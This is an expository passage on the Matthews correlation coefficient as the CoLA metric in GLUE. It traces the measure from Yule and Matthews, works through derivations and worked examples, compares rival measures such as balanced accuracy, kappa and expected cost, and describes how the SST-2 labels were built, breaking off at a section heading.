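Statisticians knew this quantity, which they now call phi, long before it was named after Matthews. In 1885, M. H. Doolittle used its square to rate a meteorologist's tornado forecasts. Pearson (1912), *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates*, refers to a correlation for two-by-two tables that he had published twelve years earlier. The usual citation is Yule (1912), *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, which derives phi as the ordinary correlation of two variables that can only be 0 or 1.

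Yule's examples were smallpox epidemics. In Sheffield in 1887–88, 3,951 of 4,151 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 278 of 552 unvaccinated patients. Yule reasoned that each case counts as either 0 or 1 vaccinated patients and either 0 or 1 recoveries, so the usual formula for correlation applies, and for Sheffield it gives 0.48.

He also showed that the coefficient combines two simpler comparisons. The recovery rate was 95.2% among the vaccinated and 50.4% among the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.448. Of those who recovered, 93.4% had been vaccinated, against 42.2% of those who died, a difference of 0.512. The correlation is the geometric mean of the two differences, √(0.448 × 0.512).

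The same calculation works for the 1,000 sentences. The second classifier accepts 80% of the good sentences and 40% of the bad ones, a difference of 0.40. Good sentences make up 82.4% of those it accepts and 43.8% of those it rejects, a difference of 0.386. The geometric mean of the two differences is again 0.39. MCC therefore reflects both how much the true label affects the system's answer and how well the answer predicts the true label.

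Yule preferred other coefficients for comparing epidemics because this coefficient changes with the proportions of patients in the table. Critics of MCC still raise the same objection.

In 1975 the biochemist Brian Matthews used the coefficient to grade predictions about a protein, T4 phage lysozyme. Several researchers had predicted from the protein's sequence of amino acids which parts of the chain coil into helices, and X-ray crystallography had since shown where the helices were. Each amino acid is either in a helix or not, and each prediction is either right or wrong about it, so the results form a confusion matrix like CoLA's. Eleven helix predictions had correlations between 0.14 and 0.42.

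A method that labels most of a protein chain "helix" will find nearly all the helices, just as a program that accepts most sentences will accept nearly all the good ones. The Biophysical Society's *Protein Structure Prediction* presents Matthews's coefficient as a measure that accounts for both over- and under-prediction. According to Chicco and Jurman, it entered machine learning in 2000, when Pierre Baldi and colleagues proposed it as a standard measure.

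### The reasons that CoLA's creators gave

In a footnote, Warstadt and colleagues describe MCC as a measure for unbalanced classes and give two reasons for choosing it. Two unrelated sets of labels have an MCC of 0 on average, whatever the balance of classes, and accuracy and F1 favour classifiers that lean towards the majority class.

Both reasons are easy to check with systems that guess. Suppose a program ignores the sentence and answers "acceptable" at random with a fixed probability. On the 1,000 sentences, its expected counts give these scores:

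| Share of sentences it accepts | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0 (by convention) |

All of these programs guess, but their accuracy and F1 rise steadily as they accept more sentences. A developer who tuned a weak system by either measure could improve its score just by making it reject fewer sentences. The convention for an undefined MCC also fits the rest of the scale, since the constant answer in the last row is the extreme case of guessing.

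Random guessing has an MCC of zero only on average. A single run on 1,000 sentences will usually score a few hundredths above or below zero.

Wang and colleagues adopted both the measure and the reasoning behind it, but they did not apply that reasoning throughout GLUE. The classes in MRPC are almost as unbalanced as those in CoLA, yet they kept the customary accuracy and F1 for MRPC. The two tasks therefore use different metrics partly because GLUE inherited them from the original datasets.

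GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which researchers use for error analysis and which does not count towards the main score. The set had no customary metric, and its three labels are unbalanced, at 42%, 35% and 23%, so Wang and colleagues score it with R₃, a version of MCC for three classes.

### Informedness and the prediction rate

The formula with four counts does not make it obvious what raises or lowers a score. A rearrangement does. Let t be the true positive rate, the share of acceptable sentences that the system accepts, and let s be the true negative rate, the share of unacceptable sentences that it rejects. Informedness is t + s − 1. (Chicco and Jurman print it as the true positive rate minus the true negative rate, which must be a slip, since a perfect classifier would then score 0.)

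The system accepts a share t of the acceptable sentences and a share 1 − s of the unacceptable ones, so

q = πt + (1 − π)(1 − s)

True positives are a share πt of all sentences. Putting both into the covariance gives

covariance = πt − πq = π(1 − π)(t + s − 1)

Dividing by the standard deviations, √[π(1 − π)] and √[q(1 − q)], leaves

MCC = informedness × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) starts from the four counts and reaches the same result by writing informedness as one minus the sum of the two error rates.

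Informedness, the first of Yule's two differences, is the acceptance rate for good sentences minus the acceptance rate for bad ones. It is 0 for any system that accepts both at the same rate, including one that always gives the same answer, so it needs no convention for that case. It also gives the two classes equal weight, however many sentences each has. In the example, rejecting one more bad sentence adds 1/300 to informedness, and accepting one more good sentence adds 1/700. Either adds 1/1,000 to accuracy.

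The second factor compares the balance of the labels with the balance of the answers. Its numerator, π(1 − π), is 0.21 for every system on the 1,000 sentences. Its denominator, q(1 − q), is largest when the system accepts half the sentences and shrinks as the answers become more one-sided. The factor is 1 when the system accepts 70% of the sentences, as the linguists did, or 30%. The classifier in the example accepts 68%, so its factor is 0.98 and its MCC of 0.39 is close to its informedness of 0.40.

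Three classifiers with the same informedness show how much the factor can matter:

| Accepts good sentences | Rejects bad sentences | Prediction rate | Informedness | Second factor | MCC | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 45% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

MCC is highest for the classifier with the most one-sided answers, which Ferrer regards as a defect. But a system cannot score well on MCC by accepting nearly everything, because its informedness then falls. A system that accepts 900 of the 1,000 sentences must accept at least 200 unacceptable ones. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its informedness is only 0.33 and its MCC is 0.51, while its F1 is 0.88.

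The two factors together determine how much an improvement raises MCC. If the classifier in the middle row correctly rejects ten more unacceptable sentences, its accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.75 and its MCC from 0.39 to 0.42. If it correctly accepts ten more acceptable sentences instead, accuracy rises by the same amount, but MCC rises only to 0.41. This difference suits CoLA's purpose because linguists wrote the unacceptable sentences to mark the limits of a construction, and a system that has not learned those limits will err mainly by accepting too many sentences.

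### Systems that the two measures rank differently

Warstadt and colleagues published both accuracy and MCC for their systems, and the two measures rank some of the systems differently on the in-domain test sentences.

For one system, the team trained a language model (a network that predicts each word from the words before it) on 100 million words of British English. To score a sentence, they compared each word's probability in context with its overall frequency and took the result for the least expected word. They then fitted a threshold on CoLA and counted sentences that scored above it as acceptable. This system has an accuracy of 0.652 and an MCC of 0.253.

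The other system is a classifier trained to distinguish real sentences from fakes. The team made the fakes by sampling strings from the language model or by shuffling some of the words in real sentences. They applied the classifier to CoLA without training it on any CoLA labels, and counted the sentences it classified as real as acceptable. The version whose word vectors were learned from the same British corpus has an accuracy of 0.728 and an MCC of 0.196. Its accuracy is more than seven points higher than the first system's, but its MCC is lower.

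The derivation above makes it possible to estimate why. Accuracy and MCC both depend only on π, t and s, so anyone who knows the two scores and the prevalence can solve for the other two quantities. Across the in-domain publications, 71.3% of the sentences are acceptable. If the same is true of the test sentences, the systems behaved roughly as follows:

| System | Accuracy | MCC | Accepts good sentences | Rejects bad sentences | Prediction rate |
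|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real/fake classifier | 0.728 | 0.196 | 96% | 15% | 0.93 |
| Always "acceptable" | 0.713 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| LSTM language model | 0.652 | 0.253 | 67% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 4-gram model | 0.474 | 0.000 | 44% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 3-gram model | 0.428 | 0.142 | 25% | 88% | 0.21 |

The real/fake classifier accepted almost every sentence, probably because CoLA's bad sentences look much more natural than the fakes the classifier was trained on. One of CoLA's is "Maryann should leaving", while one of the training fakes was "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" The classifier is barely more accurate than a baseline that always gives the same answer. The language model is less accurate than this baseline, but it caught about four times as many of the bad sentences as the classifier did.

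These are estimates, and the real/fake row is sensitive to the assumed share of acceptable sentences. If that share were 73%, the classifier would have rejected about a quarter of the bad sentences instead of 15%, but it would still have accepted far more of them than the language model did.

The last two rows are for a 4-gram and a 3-gram model, simpler language models that predict a word from only the previous three or two words. The 4-gram model did no better than guessing. The 3-gram model rejected about four sentences in five, so its accuracy was lower than the 4-gram model's, even though its rejections correlated somewhat with the labels.

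The comparison slightly favors the language models. The team fitted the language models' thresholds on nine tenths of the CoLA test set and scored the remaining tenth, in rotation, while the real/fake classifier kept the threshold from its own task. A better threshold might have raised the classifier's MCC, but the low score still fairly reflects the answers it gave.

The choice of measure did not change which of the team's systems came first. Their best system, a real/fake network with a further classifier trained on CoLA, ranks first on both measures among the systems they trained, with an in-domain accuracy of 0.772 and Matthews correlation of 0.341. On the out-of-domain sentences, the language model beats the real/fake classifier on both measures.

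Such reversals are exceptions, and MCC generally agrees with accuracy and F1. Chicco and Jurman computed all three measures for every possible confusion matrix of 1,000 examples, and found that MCC had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy and 0.78 with F1. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the measures will agree in practice, because they count every matrix equally, including many that no real system would produce.

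Chicco and Jurman also found a reversal in medical data. They trained five kinds of classifier to tell 40 colon cancer patients from 22 healthy people by gene activity. A nearest-neighbour method, which classifies each person by the most similar people in the training data, came first on accuracy (0.80) and F1 (0.87). It recognised 92% of the patients but only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, recognised 85% of the patients and 69% of the healthy people, and it came first on MCC (0.55, against 0.48 for nearest neighbour). Each test set had only about a dozen people, so even averages over ten repetitions are weak evidence of which method is better. But the reversal occurs for the same reason as in CoLA, because the larger class dominates accuracy.

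### Two scores of zero in GLUE's first results

In Wang and colleagues' first GLUE results, two models scored exactly 0.0 on the CoLA test set. (GLUE multiplies MCC by 100, so 0.39 would appear as 39.) One was CBoW, which represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors. The other was Skip-Thought, a network trained to generate the sentences before and after a given sentence in a book. The GLUE team kept both models fixed and trained only a small classifier to predict from each sentence's vector whether the sentence was acceptable.

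The paper does not explain the zeros. Most likely, both classifiers labeled every test sentence "acceptable" and the scoring program followed the usual convention of reporting this as 0. A printed 0.0 can also come from a system that uses both labels, as the 4-gram model did, but this is unlikely. Random guesses on CoLA's 1,063 test sentences typically score about three points above or below zero on GLUE's scale and would round to 0.0 only about once in 75 attempts.

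The development scores support this explanation. Skip-Thought scored 0.0 on the development set too, and CBoW scored 4.6. About 70% of the set's 1,043 sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that correctly rejected one sentence and accepted the rest would score about 4.7. Its informedness would be only about 0.003, but the second factor would be about 15 because its answers would be so one-sided. CBoW's 4.6 may therefore depend on its answers to only one or a few sentences.

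During training, a classifier learns to estimate how likely each sentence is to be acceptable. If its input contains little information about acceptability, the estimate stays near 70% for every sentence, and the answer is always "acceptable". CBoW's input contains very little information about grammar because averaging the words discards their order. "Bo read the book" and "Read Bo the book" have the same average, but only the first is acceptable English.

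A bag-of-words model does not have to end up this way. Warstadt and colleagues trained their own on CoLA, using the sum of the word vectors, and it had an in-domain accuracy of 0.502 and an MCC of 0.063. With an accuracy that far below 70%, it must have rejected many sentences, though its choices were little better than guesses. For several of their other networks, they ended training once MCC on the development set stopped improving, so a network that kept giving one answer would have shown no progress.

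The other three sentence models that the team left unchanged in GLUE's first results scored between 4.5 and 7.7 on CoLA. The simplest network that the team trained directly on the task scored 15.7. If GLUE had used accuracy for CoLA, CBoW and Skip-Thought would probably have scored about 70, not far below their 80.0 and 81.8 on SST-2, and their GLUE averages would have been several points higher.

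## Objections to Matthews correlation and the rival measures

Matthews correlation (MCC) exposes a system that gives every sentence the same label, but so do several other measures. Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman, who work on biomedical data, argue that MCC should be the standard for all two-class problems. Their critics have three main objections: the score changes with the mix of classes, it is higher for lopsided answers, and it can rise when a system makes more mistakes. Only the second matters much when researchers compare systems on the same CoLA sentences.

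### The case for MCC as the standard measure

In their 2020 paper, Chicco and Jurman imagine a classifier that has to separate 91 sick patients from 9 healthy people. It recognises 90 of the patients but also calls all nine healthy people sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, although it has not identified a single healthy person. MCC is close to zero:

MCC = (90 × 0 − 9 × 1) / √(99 × 91 × 9 × 1) = −0.03

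The paper's text mistakenly states that the classifier recognised one of the nine people. If it had, its MCC would have been 0.20, so classifying one person differently can change the MCC substantially when one class is this small.

The example is a good argument against accuracy and F1 but a weaker one for MCC in particular, because balanced accuracy also shows that the classifier is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two true classes. It is 0.49 here, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The 2020 paper mentions balanced accuracy but leaves it out of the comparison.

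Chicco and Jurman (2023) make a broader argument in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. A high MCC guarantees four high rates: the shares of positives and of negatives that the system finds, and the shares of its positive and of its negative answers that are right. By their count, high balanced accuracy guarantees three of the four, and high accuracy or F1 only two.

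How much a high MCC guarantees depends on what counts as high. MCC is the geometric mean of Yule's two differences, so its square is their product. Neither difference can exceed 1, so when MCC is positive, each difference is at least MCC², and so is each of the four rates. An MCC of 0.90 therefore guarantees rates of at least 0.81, but an MCC of 0.70 guarantees only 0.49. On 1,000 CoLA-like sentences, 700 of them acceptable, a system could accept all 700 along with 126 of the 300 unacceptable ones and still score 0.70. The linguistics students who checked CoLA's labels averaged about the same score.

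The 2023 paper argues for replacing the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a system's numerical scores rank positive examples above negative ones. That measure is not a candidate for CoLA's leaderboard score because GLUE participants upload only labels.

### The same system on different mixes of sentences

Suppose a system always accepts 80% of acceptable sentences and rejects 60% of unacceptable ones. Its informedness, the sum of the two rates minus one, is 0.40 on any test set. Its MCC and accuracy both depend on prevalence, which here is the share of sentences that are acceptable:

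| Share acceptable | Corpus with about this share | Accuracy | Informedness | MCC |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 31.5% | Norwegian learners' essays | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 50% | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 70.5% | CoLA | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 84.5% | Italian linguistics texts | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 90% | | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 99% | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

On GLUE's scale, the system would score six points lower in Italian than in English, even though it classifies sentences equally well in both languages. Its accuracy would be higher in Italian. As *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out, accuracy is an average of the two class rates weighted by prevalence, so it moves towards 0.80 as acceptable sentences become more common.

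Chicco and Jurman accept that MCC depends on prevalence. They give a formula for the dependence and show that, for any fixed pair of rates short of perfection, MCC approaches zero as either class disappears. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) report in *Never Mind the Metrics* that Chicco and others also conceded in a 2021 paper that MCC is perhaps not the best choice for comparing classifiers on different datasets, or where a dataset's prevalence is unrepresentative.

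*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (Zhu, 2020) is harsher, concluding that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on unbalanced data and is unsuitable for it. The score does fall, but that is not always a fault. With 500 good and 500 bad sentences, the system in the table rejects 400, and 300 of those rejections are right. With 900 good and 100 bad, it rejects 240, and only 60 are right. Its rejections are much less reliable in the second case, and a lower MCC reasonably reflects that.

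Chicco and Jurman count this behaviour as a strength. They trained a classifier on the records of hepatitis C patients and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, which looks good, but almost none of its positive predictions were right, and its MCC was only 0.135. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether a score should describe a classifier in general or its usefulness on a particular population.

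Acceptability judgments have no natural population that could set the prevalence. The share of acceptable sentences is 70% in CoLA, which reflects what linguists choose to print, and 31.5% in NoCoLA, which reflects how its creators turned learners' mistakes into sentences. A comparison between languages should therefore use informedness or balanced accuracy, or recalculate MCC for a common prevalence. Lovell and colleagues include a version of MCC that does this by treating the classes as equal in size.

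The problem also affects error analysis within CoLA. The share of acceptable sentences ranges from 57.1% in one source publication to 84.5% in another. The system in the table would score 0.41 on the first and 0.33 on the second, so a researcher comparing the scores might wrongly conclude that the second publication's sentences were harder.

When researchers rank systems on the whole CoLA test set, however, prevalence is the same for every system, so the objection does not apply. CoLA is also too balanced for the most extreme results to matter, since its smaller class makes up 30% of its sentences. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) studied positive classes that made up between one in a hundred and one in a million examples. For a moderately good model, the decision threshold that maximised MCC ranged from 0.53 to 0.99, almost the same range as for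 F1.

### How MCC got its reputation for balance

Zhu set out to refute the belief that MCC is "generally regarded as a balanced measure" that works even if the classes differ greatly in size. Lovell and colleagues could not find this statement in either paper Zhu cited for it. They traced the wording to Wikipedia, where the user JBom1 wrote it in 2007 in the first version of the article on MCC. That version also called MCC one of the best single-number summaries of a confusion matrix.

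In 2015 a later editor cited a paper by David Powers for the claim about the best measures, but according to Lovell and colleagues the paper "says no such thing". In 2017 another editor cited a paper for the claim about balance, though it had said only that MCC was suitable for imbalanced data. Lovell and colleagues concluded that both claims were the opinions of three anonymous editors, and suspected that uncritical quotation would make the claims true in time.

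*Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking* (2026), a paper on predicting how well cells produce antibodies, still uses this wording, justifying MCC as giving "a balanced score even if the classes are of very different sizes".

The claim's embarrassing history doesn't settle whether it is right. Guessing does score zero on average whatever the mix of classes, and CoLA's creators relied only on this. But the claim is wrong if it means that a system with the same accuracy on each class will get the same score whatever the mix.

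### Higher scores for lopsided answers

Ferrer's objection applies even when every system answers the same questions. On a test set of 500 acceptable and 500 unacceptable sentences, a system that makes 125 mistakes in each class has an MCC of 0.50, while a system that makes 250 mistakes in one class and none in the other has an MCC of 0.58. Both systems have an accuracy of 0.75 and an informedness of 0.50.

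Making all its mistakes in one class raises a weak system's Matthews correlation (MCC) more than a strong one's. With 450 mistakes, MCC is 0.10 if they are evenly split between the classes and 0.23 if they all fall in one. With 50 mistakes, it is 0.90 either way. A weak system like CBoW could therefore score almost 5 on GLUE's scale with perhaps one correct rejection.

Ferrer argues that how often a system gives a particular answer is neither good nor bad, so a measure should not depend on it. In Ferrer's examples, MCC still gives higher scores to lopsided answers even where this makes least sense, on a test set with 900 examples of one class and 100 of the other. Of three systems with an informedness of 0.10, one gives the two answers almost equally often and has an MCC of 0.06, while another chooses the rarer class 91% of the time and has an MCC of 0.10.

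MCC has some merit here. If the lopsided system makes all 250 of its mistakes by accepting bad sentences, it accepts 750 sentences, of which two thirds are good, and rejects 250, all of them bad. The even-handed system is right 75% of the time whether it accepts or rejects a sentence. Averaged over the two answers, the lopsided system is more reliable (83% against 75%), and MCC takes this into account while informedness does not.

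Even so, Ferrer has the better argument when the aim is to measure knowledge of grammar. Most classifiers score each sentence and compare the score with a threshold. If a system answers one way far too often on balanced data, its threshold is probably in the wrong place, as Ferrer notes, and moving it could reduce mistakes. It would be odd to prefer that system because of an easily corrected fault.

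The effect is large enough to matter on CoLA. Consider two systems with an informedness of 0.60 on a test set that is 70% acceptable:

| Accepts good sentences | Rejects bad sentences | Share of all sentences accepted | Informedness | MCC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 92.4% | 67.6% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Accepting slightly more sentences raises a system's score by three points on GLUE's scale, which could reverse the order of two close competitors. Comparing how often each system answered "acceptable" would help show whether a lead of that size reflects better knowledge of grammar.

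### Can more mistakes raise the score?

A measure is monotonic if an extra correct answer never lowers it and an extra mistake never raises it. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that MCC does not always have this property. The counterexample has three classes, x, y and z:

| | Truly x | Truly y | Truly z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System answers x | 10 | 43 | 0 |
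| System answers y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System answers z | 0 | 0, then 10 | 1 |

The system first gets 12 of 56 examples right. Opitz then adds ten examples of class y, all of which the system labels z. Accuracy falls from 21% to 18%, but MCC rises from 0 to 0.07.

The calculation uses the general formula for MCC with any number of classes. Let r be the number of correct answers and s the number of examples. For each class k, let p be the number of examples that truly belong to it and b the number that the system assigns to it. Then

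MCC = (rs − Σpb) / √[(s² − Σp²)(s² − Σb²)]

Before the change, rs is 12 × 56 = 672 and Σpb is 11 × 53 + 44 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 672, so MCC is zero. After the change, rs is 12 × 66 = 792 and Σpb is 11 × 53 + 54 × 2 + 1 × 11 = 702. The numerator is then 792 − 702 = 90 and the denominator is about 1,369, so MCC rises to 0.07.

The score rises because the new examples make guessing less successful. The term Σpb / s is the number of correct answers expected from a system that guesses at random but gives each label as often as this one does. It falls from 12 to 10.6 while the actual number stays at 12, so the system goes from matching chance to slightly beating it.

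This cannot happen with two classes. If a system makes one more false positive, the change in MCC has the same sign as

−FN − ½ (TP × TN − FP × FN) × [1/(TP + FP) + 1/(TN + FP)]

This could be positive only if the middle bracket were negative. But the bracket is never below −FP × FN, and each of the two fractions is at most 1/FP, so the second part of the expression can add at most FN. The total is therefore never positive, and the same argument works for a false negative. Opitz's result is correct for MCC in general but is not a reason to avoid using it on CoLA.

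The counterexample also enlarges the test set, which GLUE participants cannot do. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) calls a measure monotonic if correcting a misclassified example improves it, a definition that suits a benchmark better. Two-class MCC also satisfies this definition, according to Gösgens and colleagues in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022).

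Three-class MCC can fall when a system corrects an error, even on a fixed test set. Suppose 100 inference examples consist of 88 neutral pairs, 10 contradictions and 2 entailments. A system gets the contradictions and entailments right but labels every neutral pair "entailment". Its MCC is 0.47. If it then labels one neutral pair correctly, its MCC falls to 0.45. This could in principle affect the diagnostic set that Wang and colleagues score with three-class MCC, but the classes there are much more evenly balanced.

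Gösgens and colleagues prove that no two-class measure can at once be monotonic, give all random guessers the same expected score, and serve as a distance between sets of labels. MCC has the first two properties. These matter much more for ranking systems on CoLA than the third, which is useful mainly for measuring how far apart several sets of answers are.

### Four alternatives on one set of sentences

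The rival measures are easiest to compare on the 1,000 CoLA-like sentences, 700 of which are acceptable. In the table below, the strict system accepts 60% of the acceptable sentences and rejects 80% of the unacceptable ones. The corresponding rates are 80% and 60% for the moderate system, and 95% and 45% for the lenient system. All three have an informedness of 0.40.

| Measure | Always "acceptable" | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
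|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Expected cost, equal costs | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Expected cost, accepting a bad sentence costs three times as much | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Higher is better for every measure except expected cost.

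F1 is the least suitable measure for CoLA because it ranks a system that always gives the same answer above two systems that can partly tell good sentences from bad. Ferrer also shows that when two systems have equal error costs, F1 is higher for the one that gives the positive answer more often.

Cohen's kappa measures how far accuracy exceeds chance accuracy, as a share of the largest possible excess. For the moderate system, chance accuracy is 0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.572, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.39. Kappa equals MCC when a system accepts as many sentences as the linguists did. Otherwise it is closer to zero, so the lenient system gains less from its one-sided answers under kappa than under MCC. Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of their 2020 comparison partly because it is sensitive to the row and column totals of the confusion matrix. But MCC is sensitive to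 them too, and replacing it with kappa would change few rankings among systems that accept about 70% of the sentences.

Ferrer prefers expected cost. The researcher assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, adds up the costs of a system's mistakes and divides by the number of examples. Dividing this by the expected cost of the best constant answer gives a normalised score, in which 0 is perfect and anything above 1 is worse than always giving that answer. If accepting a bad sentence costs 3 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the moderate system's mistakes cost 3 × 120 + 140 = 500. Always answering "unacceptable" would cost 700, and always answering "acceptable" would cost 900, so the system's normalised score is 500 / 700 = 0.71.

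The last two rows of the table rank the three systems in opposite orders, so the weights given to the two kinds of error can decide the winner. CoLA tests linguistic knowledge and has no practical decision attached, so nobody can say how much worse it is to accept "Maryann should leaving" than to reject "They can sing", whereas a doctor may be able to weigh a missed tumour against an unnecessary scan. Explicit weights would make the assumptions visible, but they would still be arbitrary.

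One natural choice is to give the two classes equal weight, which on CoLA means penalising the acceptance of a bad sentence 7/3 times as heavily as the rejection of a good one. Normalised expected cost then equals one minus informedness and ranks systems in the same order as balanced accuracy, so the three systems tie.

Balanced accuracy does best in Opitz's analysis, with all five of the properties considered. It is monotonic, takes account of which class each example belongs to, is an average over classes, does not change with prevalence, and has a fixed expected value for guessing. MCC and kappa only take account of class and have a fixed expected value for guessing. This comparison overstates the difference for CoLA, because MCC is monotonic with two classes and prevalence is constant on a single test set. Being an average over classes is also just a convenience, and balanced accuracy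 has that property by definition.

MCC takes into account how often a system's rejections are correct, which balanced accuracy misses. The lenient system rejects 170 sentences, 135 of them correctly (79%), while the strict system rejects 520, 240 of them correctly (46%). The two have the same balanced accuracy, though an editor who wanted a program to flag bad sentences would have reason to prefer the lenient one.

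On the whole, balanced accuracy or informedness would have been a slightly better choice for CoLA. Both expose a model that gives every sentence the same label as reliably as MCC does. They also avoid MCC's bonus for lopsided answers and allow comparisons with corpora in other languages. The advantage is probably too small to justify switching now, since new CoLA scores would not be comparable with years of published ones.

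A simpler improvement would be to publish the two class rates next to MCC. Chicco and Jurman recommend something similar, because a low MCC shows that a classifier has done badly but not why. Because the size of each class in a fixed test set is known, readers can use the two rates to reconstruct the confusion matrix and calculate whichever measure they prefer.

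## SST-2 and the case for plain accuracy

The choice of measure matters much less for SST-2 than for CoLA, because the SST-2 test set has almost equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. A program that always gives the same answer scores about 50%, which most readers will recognise as no better than guessing. Accuracy on SST-2 still misses a good deal, mostly because of the labels and the sentences that the task leaves out, and Matthews correlation (MCC) would miss the same things.

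### From film reviews to two classes

The sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews. In 2005 Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published 10,662 excerpts from the site, half of them positive and half negative. They labeled an excerpt positive if the site had marked the whole review "fresh" and negative if it had marked the review "rotten".

Socher, Perelygin and colleagues relabeled these excerpts in much more detail in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They wanted to study how a sentence's sentiment depends on its parts, which one label per review cannot show. In "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny", for example, "disturbing" is negative, "funny" is positive, and the whole sentence is positive.

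The team removed 57 excerpts in foreign languages and ran the rest through a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. The parser divided the text into 11,855 sentences and each sentence into nested phrases, down to single words, which gave 215,154 different phrases. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. They saw ten random phrases at a time, so the rest of a sentence could not influence their rating of one part. Most workers used only five of the positions, so the team grouped the ratings into five classes, from very negative through neutral to very positive.

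The new labels therefore record how a sentence strikes a reader, which can differ from what the critic thought of the film. In their supplement, Socher and colleagues quote an excerpt that few readers would call positive, although the website marked it "fresh" because the review gave the film three stars out of five: "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine."

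The two-class version drops the neutral sentences and merges the two negative classes into one and the two positive classes into one. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), which describes a competition that used this data, converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and counts those below 0.4 as negative and those above 0.6 as positive. That leaves 6,921 training sentences, one more than Socher and colleagues had, so the original cut-offs must have been almost the same.

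The totals below are from Socher and colleagues. The class counts for the training and development sentences come from course notes by Potts (2022), one of the treebank's creators. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a newer sentiment benchmark, gives the class counts for the test sentences.

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sentences | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
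| Neutral (dropped) | 1,624 | 229 | 389 |
| Positive | 3,610 | 444 | 909 |
| Negative | 3,310 | 428 | 912 |
| Two-class total | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Positive share of two-class total | 52.2% | 50.9% | 49.9% |

GLUE's development and test sets also have 872 and 1,821 items, so they are evidently the same sentences. Its training set is different, with 67,349 items, most of them phrases. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the dataset card for a copy of this data, does not give the proportions of positive and negative items. The best available guide is Potts's count of distinct phrases in the treebank's training sentences, which has 42,672 positive and 34,944 negative phrases (55% positive).

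The near-even split comes from Pang and Lee's collection, which was half positive and half negative. Like CoLA's 70%, it reflects how researchers gathered the data, not how often critics like films.

### What accuracy loses when the classes are even

When the two classes are equal in size, accuracy is (t + s) / 2, where t and s are the true positive and true negative rates. Informedness is t + s − 1, so

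informedness = 2 × accuracy − 1

MCC equals informedness if the system also gives the two answers equally often. An accuracy of 95% then corresponds to an MCC of 0.90. Lopsided answers raise MCC only slightly at the same accuracy. If every mistake fell in one class, it would be 0.905.

Accuracy, informedness and balanced accuracy therefore rank systems in the same order on an evenly divided test set, and SST-2 is close enough to even that they do so in practice. Accuracy minus balanced accuracy is (π − 0.5)(t − s), where π is the proportion of positive sentences and t and s are the system's accuracy on positive and negative sentences. If a system does ten points better on positive sentences than on negative ones, its accuracy is 0.09 points higher than its balanced accuracy on the development set and 0.008 points lower on the test set, where a single sentence is worth 0.055 points.

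The conversion also puts GLUE's two single-sentence tasks on roughly the same scale. The table uses test scores Wang and colleagues published for their first systems and assumes that each system labeled about half the SST-2 sentences positive. ELMo is a pretrained language model that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words.

| System | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 as MCC × 100 | CoLA MCC × 100 |
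|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CBoW (average of word vectors) | 80.0 | 60 | 0.0 |
| Skip-Thought | 81.8 | 64 | 0.0 |
| Simplest network trained on the task | 85.9 | 72 | 15.7 |
| The same network with ELMo | 90.2 | 80 | 35.0 |

CBoW scores 80 points higher on SST-2 than on CoLA with the published metrics, and 60 points higher when both are scored with MCC. Most of the gap therefore reflects how much easier SST-2 was for these systems. A program that ignores word order can often identify sentiment from a word like "dull" or "terrific", but few words indicate bad grammar by themselves.

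The change of scale also affects how large an improvement looks. ELMo added 4.3 points to the network's accuracy on SST-2, which is equivalent to 8.6 points of MCC.

### Why GLUE uses accuracy for SST-2

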